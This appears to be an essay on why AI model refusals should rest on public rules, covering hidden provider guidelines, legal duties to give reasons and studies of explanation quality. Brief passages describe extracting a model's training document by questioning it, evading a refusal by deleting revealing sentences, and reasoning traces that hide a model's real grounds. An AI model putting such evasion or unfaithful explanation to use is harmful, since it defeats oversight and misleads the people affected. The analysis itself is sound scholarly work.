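The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the public text "may not include every detail" but that it is fully consistent with the behaviour OpenAI intends. That version also let OpenAI issue instructions through "detailed policies", which neither users nor businesses building on its models could override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the Spec does not cover "every internal policy distinction".

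Consistency with the public text is a weak guarantee, because a public rule against helping with wrongdoing is consistent both with an internal rule that treats hiding from the police as a sign of crime and with one that doesn't.

Anthropic's public document has the same gap. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic may also write more specific guidelines and use some of them mainly in training, "without broad publication". Their examples include where to draw the line on medical advice, how to handle ambiguous cybersecurity requests, and how to recognise particular jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules. They expect most of the guidelines to look mundane to outsiders and want each one to be explicable by the constitution's principles. Anthropic still called the constitution its "final authority" in the web version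 in late November 2026.

The same public principles could explain many different unpublished guidelines. In the case of the instructor and her practice website, one guideline might have Claude refuse unless she proves that the site is isolated, and another might have it take a teacher's word. The constitution's principles about avoiding harm could explain the first, and those about avoiding needless refusals could explain the second. She could read the whole constitution and still not know which guideline Claude had learned.

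Publishing everything would not entirely solve this problem, because Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They acknowledge that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, and make violations easier to identify. A user can read the considerations Claude should weigh and still find it hard to show that Claude weighed them wrongly.

Publishing a policy now also doesn't guarantee that the company will keep its policy public. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that late in 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training, and the company published the constitution in January 2026. Until then, the public could read the policy only because it had leaked. A reader commenting on the forum post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* argues that even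 a complete public spec is of little use unless the company commits to keeping it complete, since it could otherwise move its real rules elsewhere later without breaking any promise.

The same commenter wants companies to publish the specs of models they use only internally. Anthropic's constitution covers only its mainline, general-access models. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) speaks for himself, not for Anthropic, and treats coverage of internal models as part of an ideal that the constitution does not fully meet.

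### Instructions that businesses keep to themselves

A business that builds a product on a model adds its own rules. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a Pepsi customer-service bot, which follows the provider's spec first, then Pepsi's instructions, then the user's. Pepsi can use a message that the user normally can't see to restrict the bot to questions about Pepsi.

Askell and colleagues discuss an airline that tells Claude not to talk about current weather, even if a customer asks. The airline gives no reason, but a new employee would assume it had one, probably to avoid seeming to give official advice on delays. Claude should follow the instruction and tell the customer it can't discuss the subject. Whatever a business instructs, Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it can't help with, "even if it can't say why", so that they can look for help elsewhere.

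That is enough for the weather, because the customer can check a forecast, but not for a loan applicant whose lender has secretly instructed the model to reject anyone who has been in their job for less than six months. Another lender may have the same rule, and she would not know to wait before applying there.

In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI promised ChatGPT users transparency about the important rules and the reasons behind them. It encouraged but did not require businesses that use its models to do the same, partly because users can always get a transparent experience from OpenAI's own products. That reason doesn't apply to the applicant, who can't get this lender's loan through those products.

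### Why rules should be public

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller made the classic case for publishing rules. He imagined a king named Rex who writes a legal code, keeps it secret, and uses it to decide his subjects' cases. Fuller held that a ruler who publishes none of his rules has failed to make law, rather than made bad law. He argued that publication is worthwhile even if only one person in a hundred reads the rules, because others follow the example of those who have. Publication also lets the public criticise the rules and helps keep the officials who apply them in check.

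Fuller's point about guiding conduct applies only partly to a provider's content rules, because someone who makes a forbidden request usually just gets a refusal and can try again, while someone who breaks a secret criminal law may go to prison. His points about criticism and checking apply almost fully. OpenAI makes similar points, arguing that people need to be able to question how AI treats them and to tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. In one of its published examples, a model breaks the rules by raising ethical objections before helping a user with a business plan for a tobacco company. A user who receives such a lecture can point to the example, whereas without it she could complain only that she disliked the answer.

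John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) requires people choosing principles of justice for their society to choose ones that everyone could know and publicly acknowledge. Rawls was writing about a society's basic structure, meaning its constitution and main economic and social arrangements, and warned that the same principles may not suit private associations. A chatbot's content rules would therefore seem to fall outside this publicity condition. But OpenAI expects AI to become "a foundational technology for society, analogous to basic internet infrastructure", and the closer AI comes to that, the harder it is for the company to claim the freedom of a private association.

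Rawls also allowed part of an institution to keep its rules private, provided they serve generally accepted ends and do not harm anyone outside it. An unpublished guideline about good coding practice would pass this test, but one that denies the instructor her practice site might not.

Lawyers call rules that officials apply but do not publish "secret law." The objection to secret law is strongest when nobody can escape the officials' power, and a chatbot user can at least switch to a competitor. OpenAI relies on this to some extent. It gives businesses wide latitude and trusts that those with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive. But competition is poor at correcting restrictions that customers don't know about, and it doesn't help a loan applicant who never chose the model.

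Still, some refusals need no published rule. Explaining how to build a bomb is obviously dangerous, and that danger justifies a model's refusal whether or not a policy covers it. Publication matters more when the provider or lender has chosen one of several reasonable limits. Nothing about lending makes debts of 45 percent of income acceptable and 46 percent unacceptable. An applicant just above the limit has reason to accept the result if the lender set the limit in advance, announced it and applies it to everyone. If the lender keeps it private, she can't tell whether the lender applied an existing limit or invented one to justify rejecting her.

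### What secrecy protects

The best argument for secrecy is that publishing detailed rules helps people evade them. If Anthropic published the jailbreak patterns it teaches Claude to recognise, attackers would use different ones.

Disclosing a rule does less harm when meeting its condition also achieves its purpose. A borrower who learns about the 45 percent limit and pays down her debts has done what the lender wanted. But a user who learns that "so the cops can't find me" led a model to refuse his request can delete those words without changing his plans. Providers therefore have a better case for hiding the signs a model uses to detect wrongdoing than for hiding the standard that defines it.

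Other institutions keep such signs private. US law lets the Internal Revenue Service withhold the standards it uses to select tax returns for audit. But those standards determine only whose return is examined, and a public tax code determines what that person owes. When a model refuses a request because of a suspicious phrase, the refusal rests on the secret sign alone, and no review under a public rule follows. The comparison supports secret triggers for a review better than secret grounds for a final decision.

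Frequent change is a weaker argument for secrecy. OpenAI published five updates to its Model Spec in less than fourteen months. Its *Model Release Notes* summarise those from September, October and December 2025 and August 2026, and the fifth came in October 2026. Companies can also announce changes before they take effect. Anthropic announced on October 8, 2026 that its usage policy would forbid sustained, needless cruelty to Claude from November 12, according to Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*.

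Frequent changes to the Spec also mean that a user could correctly quote the current rule to a model that still applies an older one. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and training may lag behind it.

A policy is also hard to keep secret when the model has learned it. Weiss extracted Claude's constitution by questioning the model, and people who want to evade other rules can try the same method. If they succeed, they will know the policy while ordinary users still don't.

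### Partial disclosure

A provider can publish a principle and keep the threshold private. Anthropic's cruelty rule, as Goa quotes it, exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and testing, but doesn't specify how many messages make abuse sustained. Keeping the threshold private does little harm if it is more lenient than the published rule suggests. In 1984 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen described a similar arrangement in criminal law, where the public is told a strict rule of conduct while judges decide cases by gentler rules, such as the defence of duress. A hidden threshold stricter than the public rule is much harder to defend, because it denies people what the public rule led them to expect.

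Naming the category of rule in the refusal is even less risky for a provider. Anthropic already does this for developers when a classifier blocks a request to Claude. The instructor would learn that she needs to address cyberattacks rather than, say, copyright, while an attacker would learn almost nothing.

Alternatively, the provider could show its full policy to a regulator, who could check that the internal rules fit the public principles and do not discriminate. This would preserve Fuller's check on the people who apply the rules without helping anyone evade them. But a person who was refused would still have no rule to argue from, and the regulator would probably never look at her case.

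The provider might also show the regulator a different policy from the one it used. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues suggested addressing this with a cryptographic commitment. The provider publishes a kind of digital fingerprint of its policy, which reveals nothing about the contents. If it later produces the policy, the regulator can check the text against the fingerprint to confirm that it hasn't changed since. For a language model, this would prove which policy the provider had written, but not that the model followed it.

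gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open-weight classifier, applies a policy that the customer supplies. A forum could write its own harassment rules, have the model judge posts under them, and revise them without retraining the model. Because anyone can download the model, a member who had the rules could run her deleted post through it several times to see whether the result stayed the same, and reword the rule she disputes to see whether the verdict changed. But the forum can keep its rules as private as OpenAI keeps its own.

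### One refusal at three levels

Suppose the user who sent o1 the encoded request runs a lawful site and wants to hide from local police who extort money from people in his business. The table shows what he could dispute if OpenAI disclosed more of its reasons. The rule's wording in the last row is invented because OpenAI has not published the original.

| What he receives | What he can dispute |
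|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that." | Only the result, since he would have to guess whether the problem was the pornography, the cipher or the police |
| The category, "help with wrongdoing" | Whether his request belongs in it, since his site is lawful |
| The rule, "refuse if the user probably intends to break the law", and the fact that o1 relied on his wish to avoid the police | Whether that wish makes lawbreaking probable, and whether "probably" is a fair standard |

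o1 gave him the first. OpenAI changed the Spec's refusal style in September 2025 and expected the change to make models more transparent about safety boundaries, so later models may name the category more often. Anthropic's constitution guarantees no more than the first level. It requires Claude to be open about the fact that it isn't helping, but lets it withhold its reasons when that seems prudent.

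The second level is a large improvement and adds little risk, but it could still mislead him. He might send proof that the site is legal, when o1 objected to hiding from the police. At the third level, he can answer that objection directly. If OpenAI gives him the official wording, he can also check whether o1 recalled the rule correctly.

A criminal could use the same information to leave the police out of his next request, though he could probably find out what to omit anyway by deleting sentences until the model complied. OpenAI could reduce the risk by disclosing the rule and withholding the sign that o1 relied on. The honest user could then deny that he intended to break the law, but he couldn't challenge o1's inference that he did, because he wouldn't know it was based on hiding.

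## Would a reasoning trace satisfy a legal duty to give reasons?

OpenAI probably broke no law when o1 refused the encoded request in one sentence. A private company can generally decline to write something without explaining why. Legal duties to give reasons apply to particular kinds of decision, such as refusing a loan or deleting a post, and they fall on the organisation that makes the decision, whatever software it uses.

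| Law | Who owes reasons | To whom | What can happen if the reasons fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 (EU) | The organisation that controls the personal data | The subject of an automated decision with serious effects | Complaint, lawsuit, compensation, fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | The organisation using a high-risk system | A person the decision affects badly | Complaint to a national authority, national penalties |
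| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | The lender | The refused applicant | Damages, including up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual case |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 (EU) | A hosting service | A user whose content or account it restricts | Complaint, lawsuit, fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Administrative Procedure Act (US) | A federal agency | The people affected and the reviewing court | The court sets the decision aside and the agency must decide again |

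### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Scholars long disagreed about whether this is a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it is.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a 10-euro-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. The information it gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information did not match the profiling behind the refusal.

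The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

A full reasoning trace would usually be in the wrong form to satisfy the duty, because it can run to thousands of words and include false starts. A summary has a better form, but it meets the duty only if it reports how the system actually used the person's data. A lender that passes on its provider's summary to an applicant can't know whether it does. Like Dun & Bradstreet, the lender could end up giving an explanation that reads well but doesn't match the decision.

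The Vienna court also wanted CK to be able to check what the company told her. Its expert recommended giving her the data, formula and values behind her score, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. Comparing applicants would also show that the lender's letter about debts was misleading.

But other people's scores are personal data, and formulas may be trade secrets. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case from the Court of Justice of the European Union, a company that wants to withhold such material must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law cannot exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret. So a provider's fear of distillation would not settle whether an applicant may see the reasoning about her loan. The GDPR also lets authorities demand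 information from companies that process data on someone else's behalf. If a lender holds only an encrypted trace, an authority might be able to get the readable version from the provider and compare it with the summary.

The press release suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result. A lender can find this out without relying on the trace, by resubmitting an application 50 times with the applicant's debts lowered from 52 to 44 percent of her income, then 50 times with only her postcode changed. If the postcode changes the result and the debts don't, the debts are the wrong reason to give her.

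An applicant might also ask for the trace itself, because Article 15 includes a right to a copy of one's personal data. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not the applicant's personal data, although the facts about him were. In 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. A trace about a loan contains facts about the applicant, assessments of her and an interpretation of the lending policy, and she would have a better claim to the facts and assessments than to the interpretation.

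The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but a lender can't avoid it just by having a clerk sign the letter. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

### The AI Act and its new dates

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more decisions in which people take part. It applies when an organisation makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation owes her a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring and access to public benefits.

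A trace can't explain the system's role in a decision, because the model finishes writing it before anyone uses its output. If a loan officer reads the model's recommendation, checks two payslips and refuses the loan, the organisation must also describe what she did. A summary of the trace might supply some of the main elements of the decision, but only if they were also her reasons.

Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which now apply to uses such as credit scoring from December 2, 2027. However, the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm A&O Shearman's guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also treats provisions that the amendments did not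 postpone as applying from August 2, 2026.

Yet Article 86 may have little effect for now. The provision that classifies these systems as high-risk has been postponed, so a lender could argue that its system does not legally count as high-risk until December 2027. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption would let a lender keep using an unchanged system after 2027 without owing explanations under Article 86. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right, so people will mostly rely on the GDPR for fully automated decisions anyway.

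### Refusing credit in the United States

A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender can't just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or policies, or that her score was too low. The statement of reasons must name the fact about her that counted against her. A trace that ends "this application does not comply with the lending policy" would therefore be inadequate, even if it were perfectly faithful.

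The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered, including every principal one. The letter about debts would break this rule because it left out the postcode. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding "too short". The US rule therefore requires lenders to state the basis of a decision accurately, but requires little that would help an applicant judge whether the decision was valid.

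In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the CFPB told lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from this duty, and that they may not choose the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one. The bureau withdrew dozens of other guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the regulation and its commentary rather than from such guidance.

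Language models don't fit this framework well. A model would probably count as a "judgmental system" under Regulation B, which uses the term for any method other than a statistically validated credit score. The commentary requires reasons for such systems to relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, but when a model decides, there may be no such person. A lender that copied its reasons from the trace would risk giving reasons that didn't determine the decision, since models often keep the same verdict when researchers swap the law they cite. It would be safer to have the model read the payslips and a fixed rule calculate the debts and decide, because the lender could then take the actual reason from the rule.

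### Deleted posts and refused prompts

A forum that uses gpt-oss-safeguard to judge its members' posts can't keep its rules entirely private in the EU, because the Digital Services Act requires online services to set out their moderation policies in their terms and conditions. When a hosting service removes a post or suspends an account for breaking those terms, Article 17 requires it to provide a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts the service relied on, the term it applied and why the post breaks it. It must also disclose any use of automated tools and explain how to challenge the decision. Platforms, except those run by the smallest companies, must also have a complaints system and can't decide complaints by automated means alone.

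This duty comes closest to what a policy-citing trace already contains: a rule, a fact and an application of the rule to the fact. A good summary of the trace could supply much of the required statement. The forum would also have to explain how to appeal and make sure that the cited rule is in its published terms. If the classifier had relied on a private guideline about sarcasm, for example, the forum would have to show which published term the post broke.

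A chatbot's refusal probably doesn't count as a restriction under Article 17, so the provider would owe no reasons to the instructor whose request about a practice website was refused. Hosting means storing information that users provide, and a chatbot that saves conversations arguably does this. But when the model refuses a request, the provider doesn't remove or hide anything the user supplied. Suspending part of the service would also require reasons, but calling a refusal a suspension stretches the word, since the user can type another request straight away. The case for requiring reasons is much stronger when a provider closes someone's account because of what she typed, or takes down a customised chatbot that she had published.

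### Reasons that come too late

US federal agencies must defend their decisions on the grounds they gave when they acted. The rule takes its name from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares during a reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert those shares into stock in the new company. The commission thought earlier court decisions on managers' duties required this, but the Supreme Court found that they did not. In court, the commission's lawyers offered a better argument based on its experience with reorganisations. The justices would not uphold the order on that ground, because the commission had not relied on it when it issued the order.

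The commission then reconsidered, reached the same result on the new ground, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. So a party can win under the *Chenery* rule and still lose when the case is reconsidered. The rule ensures that the body with authority to decide makes the judgment itself, instead of leaving its lawyers to find a reason later.

Suppose a benefits agency uses a language model to assess claims. A trace written before the answer at least exists when the agency acts. If an official asks the model a week later why it recommended refusal, the model generates a new text, which may contain reasons that were not in the trace. The agency could not use those reasons to defend its decision. In a 2020 case about immigrants who had arrived as children, the Supreme Court let an agency elaborate on its original reasons but not add new ones. A court could apply the same distinction here by comparing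 the later explanation with the trace. It could do the same with a summary, even one that a second model wrote seconds after the trace. The agency therefore has a strong reason to keep readable traces and avoid products that return only encrypted ones.

But a trace isn't the agency's own reasoning just because it existed when the agency decided. *Chenery* concerns the grounds on which the agency acted, and an agency acts through its officials. An official can make the trace's reasons the agency's by reading, checking and adopting them, but approving the recommendation without reading them adopts only the result.

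### Reasons that are contrived

A reason given at the time of a decision can also be false. In 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the next US census would ask about citizenship, because he said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal records showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court found that the evidence before Ross could have supported his choice. It still rejected the decision because the stated reason "seems to have been contrived", and the government then dropped the question.

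As with the lender's misleading letter, the reason given for the decision was not the real one. The decision failed because of this, though it might have been justified. The Court held that the duty to explain exists so that courts and the public can examine genuine reasons, and that accepting contrived ones would defeat that purpose.

A trace written before the answer could fail this test too. Ri and colleagues could often predict a refusal from a model's internal state before it wrote anything. However, an early decision isn't enough to make a reason contrived. The Court saw nothing improper in an official taking office with a policy in mind and asking lawyers to find support for it. It also held that unstated additional motives do not by themselves invalidate a stated reason. Ross's explanation failed because it did not match the rest of the record. The equivalent for a language model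 would be a test showing that the rule it cited made no difference to its answer, while something it didn't mention did.

"Contrived" also suggests that somebody meant to mislead, but training can produce a false reason that nobody intended. A court might therefore hesitate to call a trace contrived, even though an accidental false reason is as useless for scrutiny as a deliberate one.

Both doctrines apply to federal agencies, not to OpenAI or a private lender. Even with agencies, courts rarely look beyond the official explanation, and normally require strong evidence of bad faith before allowing an inquiry into what officials were thinking.

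### Do human judges do any better?

One objection to that reluctance is that it may be unfair to demand more from a machine than from a person. People also rationalise, and the law mostly accepts their written reasons without checking whether they acted on those reasons.

Some evidence supports the first part. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that two other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge decided an appeal by a man convicted of helping others commit war crimes. The researchers varied whether the precedent supported the conviction, and whether the defendant had later shown remorse and worked for reconciliation or had mocked the tribunal. The legal question was whether his help had to be specifically directed at the crimes, so his later conduct should not have affected the decision.

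When the precedent supported the conviction, every judge upheld it for the unsympathetic defendant, but only 40 percent did for the sympathetic one. GPT-4o upheld it in 24 of 25 runs for one defendant and all 25 for the other. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, which dealt with the usual legal points. Only about eight judges decided each version of the case, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Posner and Saran also point out that a judge might have taken remorse as evidence about the defendant's state of mind. If so, sympathy would have had a legal role, but the judges still left it out of their explanations.

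When Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a different instruction, to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, it approved the conviction more often for the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of what the judges did. Its explanations did not mention sympathy either. Sympathy affected some newer models but not others.

Posner and Saran observe that an AI judge that fully imitated human judges would have to hide how it really decided, and they doubt a democracy would accept this. But on their own evidence, democracies already accept it from human judges. One possible defence is that courts have written records and appeals, so they do not depend on judges being sincere.

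This defence works for errors that a reader can find in the reasons. Three of the 31 judges voted to reverse the conviction after giving reasons that supported upholding it, and an appeal court could notice this from the text alone. The neighbour with debts of 30 percent could win an appeal by showing her payslips, whatever had caused the refusal. A benefits agency could offer the same protection if it kept the claim, the model version, the policy and the trace on file, and gave a person the power to change the result. Sending the appeal back to the same model would offer much weaker protection, since the new run would share whatever bias affected the first.

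Appeals do little to expose hidden influences. Each judge's opinion in the experiment might have survived review, because sympathy's influence appeared only when the researchers compared judges given different defendants. The applicant with debts of 52 percent would lose her appeal, and the reviewer would never learn about the postcodes.

The law tolerates this in people partly because it has no good alternative, since nobody can make a judge forget a case and decide it again with a different defendant. An agency can run that test on a language model in an afternoon. The model may also decide thousands of claims with the same bias, whereas human judges differ from one another and hear each other's appeals. So it is reasonable to require more of the model, as long as the extra requirement is testing across cases and not a sincerity that no court requires of its judges. Posner and Saran are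 more cautious. They can imagine AI deciding low-stakes disputes under mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the results.

### A proposal for legally valid justifications

Some legal scholars want AI systems themselves to give the kind of reasons that the law expects from officials. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to build legal rules and methods into AI design, including co-author Gillian Hadfield's idea that AI systems should have to provide legally valid justifications for their decisions. Kolt and colleagues argue that giving reasons makes oversight easier, respects people as rational beings, and partly makes up for the public's inability to watch those who act on its behalf. They think monitoring reasoning traces could help, but warn that traces often fail to give the real reasons for an output.

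Lawyers could check such justifications against statutes and facts now, even though the problem of faithfulness is unsolved. But the lender's letter about debts could pass the same check. The GDPR and Regulation B already require disclosure of the factors that were actually used, so a requirement of legal validity would be a useful addition to those rules but a poor replacement for them.

The cited rule would also have to be law. o1 appealed to OpenAI's policy, which no legislature adopted. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) argues that even when a model cites a real statute, similar wording is not enough. A legally adequate answer has to identify which version was in force on the relevant date and which official act made it valid. It must also keep each provision in context. For example, one item in Article 150 of Brazil's constitution names religious bodies and their charities,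 but the words forbidding government action against them appear only in the article's opening clause. A model would therefore need to retrieve the law from a source that records versions and dates.

Kolt and colleagues present legal alignment as a complement to regulation. They discuss justifications only briefly, and don't say who would be entitled to one or what would happen if it turned out to be invalid. A legislature would have to settle both points before a person could enforce a requirement to provide justifications.

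## What can users, affected people and regulators do with the reasons they receive?

The lender in an earlier example had two grounds for refusing an applicant but named only one. The applicant fixed that problem and was refused again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tests explanations written by language models for the same fault. In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. One rule excludes households with net assets above $100,000, another excludes households that own a home suitable to live in, and both apply to this family. Gemma-4-12B, an open-weight model, was given the rules and the application in its prompt. Its explanation said that the family's assets were above the limit and cited the correct regulation, but did not mention the home. If the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, the agency will refuse again because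 of the home.

The model wrote only the explanation here. The decision followed from fixed rules, so the excess assets were certainly a real ground for it, and enough to justify the refusal. But to reverse the decision, the family has to remove every ground. Even if it proved on appeal that the agency had overvalued its savings, it would still not get housing, because the other grounds would remain.

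### When a true reason gives recourse

Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites, without changing what the person asked for, could reverse the decision. Let *F* be all the facts that the rules consider, *x* the person's case and *D* the decision rule. Let *G* be the facts that define the request, such as which kind of student aid she wants, and let *C*(*e*) be the facts that explanation *e* cites. The facts she may change are then Δ = *C*(*e*) \ *G*, meaning the cited facts that are not part of the request, and

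RV(*e*) = 1 if and only if *D*(*y*) = Allow for some case *y* that matches *x* on every fact outside Δ.

A reason here is a minimal set of facts that guarantees refusal of the request. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when Δ contains at least one fact from every reason. If Δ misses a reason entirely, changing the facts in Δ leaves that reason intact, and the request is refused again. If Δ includes a fact from every reason, the facts outside Δ don't guarantee refusal, so some change to the facts in Δ must lead to approval.

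Two reasons count against the family, {assets} and {home}. They share no fact, so an explanation that cites only one cannot give recourse. One reason can be enough when the reasons overlap. In a set of access rules modelled on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, every reason involved the person's role, so changing the role could remove them all.

Arunkumar V turned seven rule systems into programs. Four control access to computer systems, and the others cover food assistance, public housing and federal student aid in the United States. In six of them, for 95 to 100 percent of refusals with two or more reasons, no single reason gave recourse. These percentages are shares of the possible combinations of facts, not of real applicants, so they do not measure how often people receive such refusals.

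### What 20 models wrote

Arunkumar V then collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models. The prompt asked for a note of two to four sentences for an audit log. The table shows how often the explanations gave recourse when a refusal had several reasons.

| Models | Explanations that gave recourse |
|---|---|
| 11 open models, 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% |
| 4 open models, 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% |
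| 5 commercial Claude and GPT models | 92–99% |

Four of the open models scored 40 to 77 percent with little reasoning and 89 to 99 percent with more. A reasoning trace can therefore help an applicant who never sees it, because the model writes her a better letter. The commercial models did worse on refusals with four or more reasons, averaging 84 percent.

When a refusal had several reasons, checking whether the cited reasons were correct did almost nothing to identify explanations that gave no recourse. Arunkumar V measured each check by the probability that it ranks a random explanation that gives recourse above a random one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the smaller open models, the correctness check scored 0.93 when a refusal had one reason and 0.49 when it had several. Among 17,859 explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37 percent gave no recourse.

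Language models acting as judges made the same mistake when asked whether the reasons were correct, giving 84 to 89 percent of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. GPT-6 Luna's ratings scored 0.97 when it judged whether acting on the explanation would work, but those of Qwen3.8-27B, a weaker judge, scored only 0.67. Lawyers who compared the housing letter with the regulations and the family's accounts would also approve it. The official commentary on Regulation B advises lenders that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, so a lender could follow that advice and leave an applicant unaware of a fifth reason.

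Recourse validity is also a lenient standard, because an explanation can pass without saying which change would work. Arunkumar V had 13 models write to the applicant directly, then applied exactly the changes the models proposed. Depending on the model, the advice worked in 8 to 56 percent of cases, although 37 to 95 percent of the explanations were recourse-valid.

Adding one sentence that asked for every rule behind the refusal improved all 14 open models that had started below 90 percent, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking the model to tell the person exactly what to change did not help. Computing every reason from the rules and giving the model the list worked best, raising three small models to an average of 95 percent. Complete lists are longer, and listing every barrier to a computer system could help an intruder, but that security risk is a poor reason to withhold a housing rule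 from a family.

The model also needs the policy text. Without it, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 97 to 58 percent overall, and from 100 to 15 percent on housing. If an agency gives a chatbot only the application and the decision, the chatbot will probably guess.

Some applicants cannot do anything to qualify because they were refused over facts they cannot reasonably change, such as citizenship. When Arunkumar V treated such facts as fixed, between 45 and 86 percent of the refusals with several reasons in the three benefit systems left the applicant with no way to qualify. An honest letter would say so and save the applicant the trouble of reapplying. The study did not test whether models write such letters.

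All these results require an exact decision rule. When a language model refuses a request, nobody can list its reasons in full, and a probability has to replace *D*. A tester could still change the facts that the refusal cites, resample, and see whether the model helps more often. But the 92 to 99 percent figure only measures how well commercial models explain other people's rules, so it doesn't show how well they explain their own refusals.

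### What visible reasoning does for users

People using a chatbot often read its reasoning to decide whether to believe the answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well 800 participants did this on moral scenarios that combined text and images. The researchers introduced flaws into the models' step-by-step reasoning by leaving things out, adding contradictions or inserting false details. Participants tended to trust reasoning that led to a conclusion they agreed with, whatever its flaws.

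A confident tone also made participants scrutinise the reasoning less, but it barely changed how much they agreed with the model or said they trusted it. A provider that only surveyed its users about trust would therefore miss the effect. If people read chatbots' reasoning the same way outside the laboratory, users who get the answer they wanted are the least likely to notice a bad argument for it.

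Full traces are hard work to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), separate groups of people saw DeepSeek R1's original traces, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, or algorithm-generated traces known to be correct. People found R1's original traces the most mentally demanding and frustrating. This is a reason to offer summaries, separate from providers' commercial reasons for withholding traces.

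Making reasoning easier to read does not necessarily help people judge answers better. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 80 people read either ordinary reasoning about mathematical word problems or a version designed for readers. They found the redesigned version more useful and easier to use, but it did not significantly change how accurately they judged the answers, how likely they were to correct them or how much they trusted them. The study was small enough that it could have missed a modest benefit, and the participants had little at stake.

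Asking readers whether they understood is not a safe substitute for testing them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which compares traces, summaries and other explanations, includes a question about whether the reasoning helped participants understand how the model reached its answer. Someone who read the argument that fish is a cause of cancer, which omitted the hint that led the model to that answer, could sincerely say yes and be wrong.

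*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that, among about 600 participants, those who received an explanation for a refusal viewed it less negatively than those who did not. The benefit appeared among people with an average or high need for cognitive closure (a preference for definite answers), but not among those with a low need for it. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

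Partial help may matter more to users than reasons. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared several ways of refusing and found that people rated all of them below full compliance. They objected least when the model gave general information on the topic, even without details they could act on. For the instructor who wants a practice website, a general account of how such sites work might be more useful than the name of the rule behind the refusal.

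But users' reactions are a poor test of whether a refusal was right. In the same study, people with malicious purposes reacted more negatively to a deserved refusal than people with innocent purposes did to a mistaken one. A provider that trained its model to get good ratings for refusals might placate malicious users.

### Where a refused user can appeal

OpenAI and Anthropic accept appeals from people whose accounts they have closed. Neither appears to offer users a way to have a person review a single refused request and reply to them. Users can complain with a thumbs-down button, but this does not reopen the decision.

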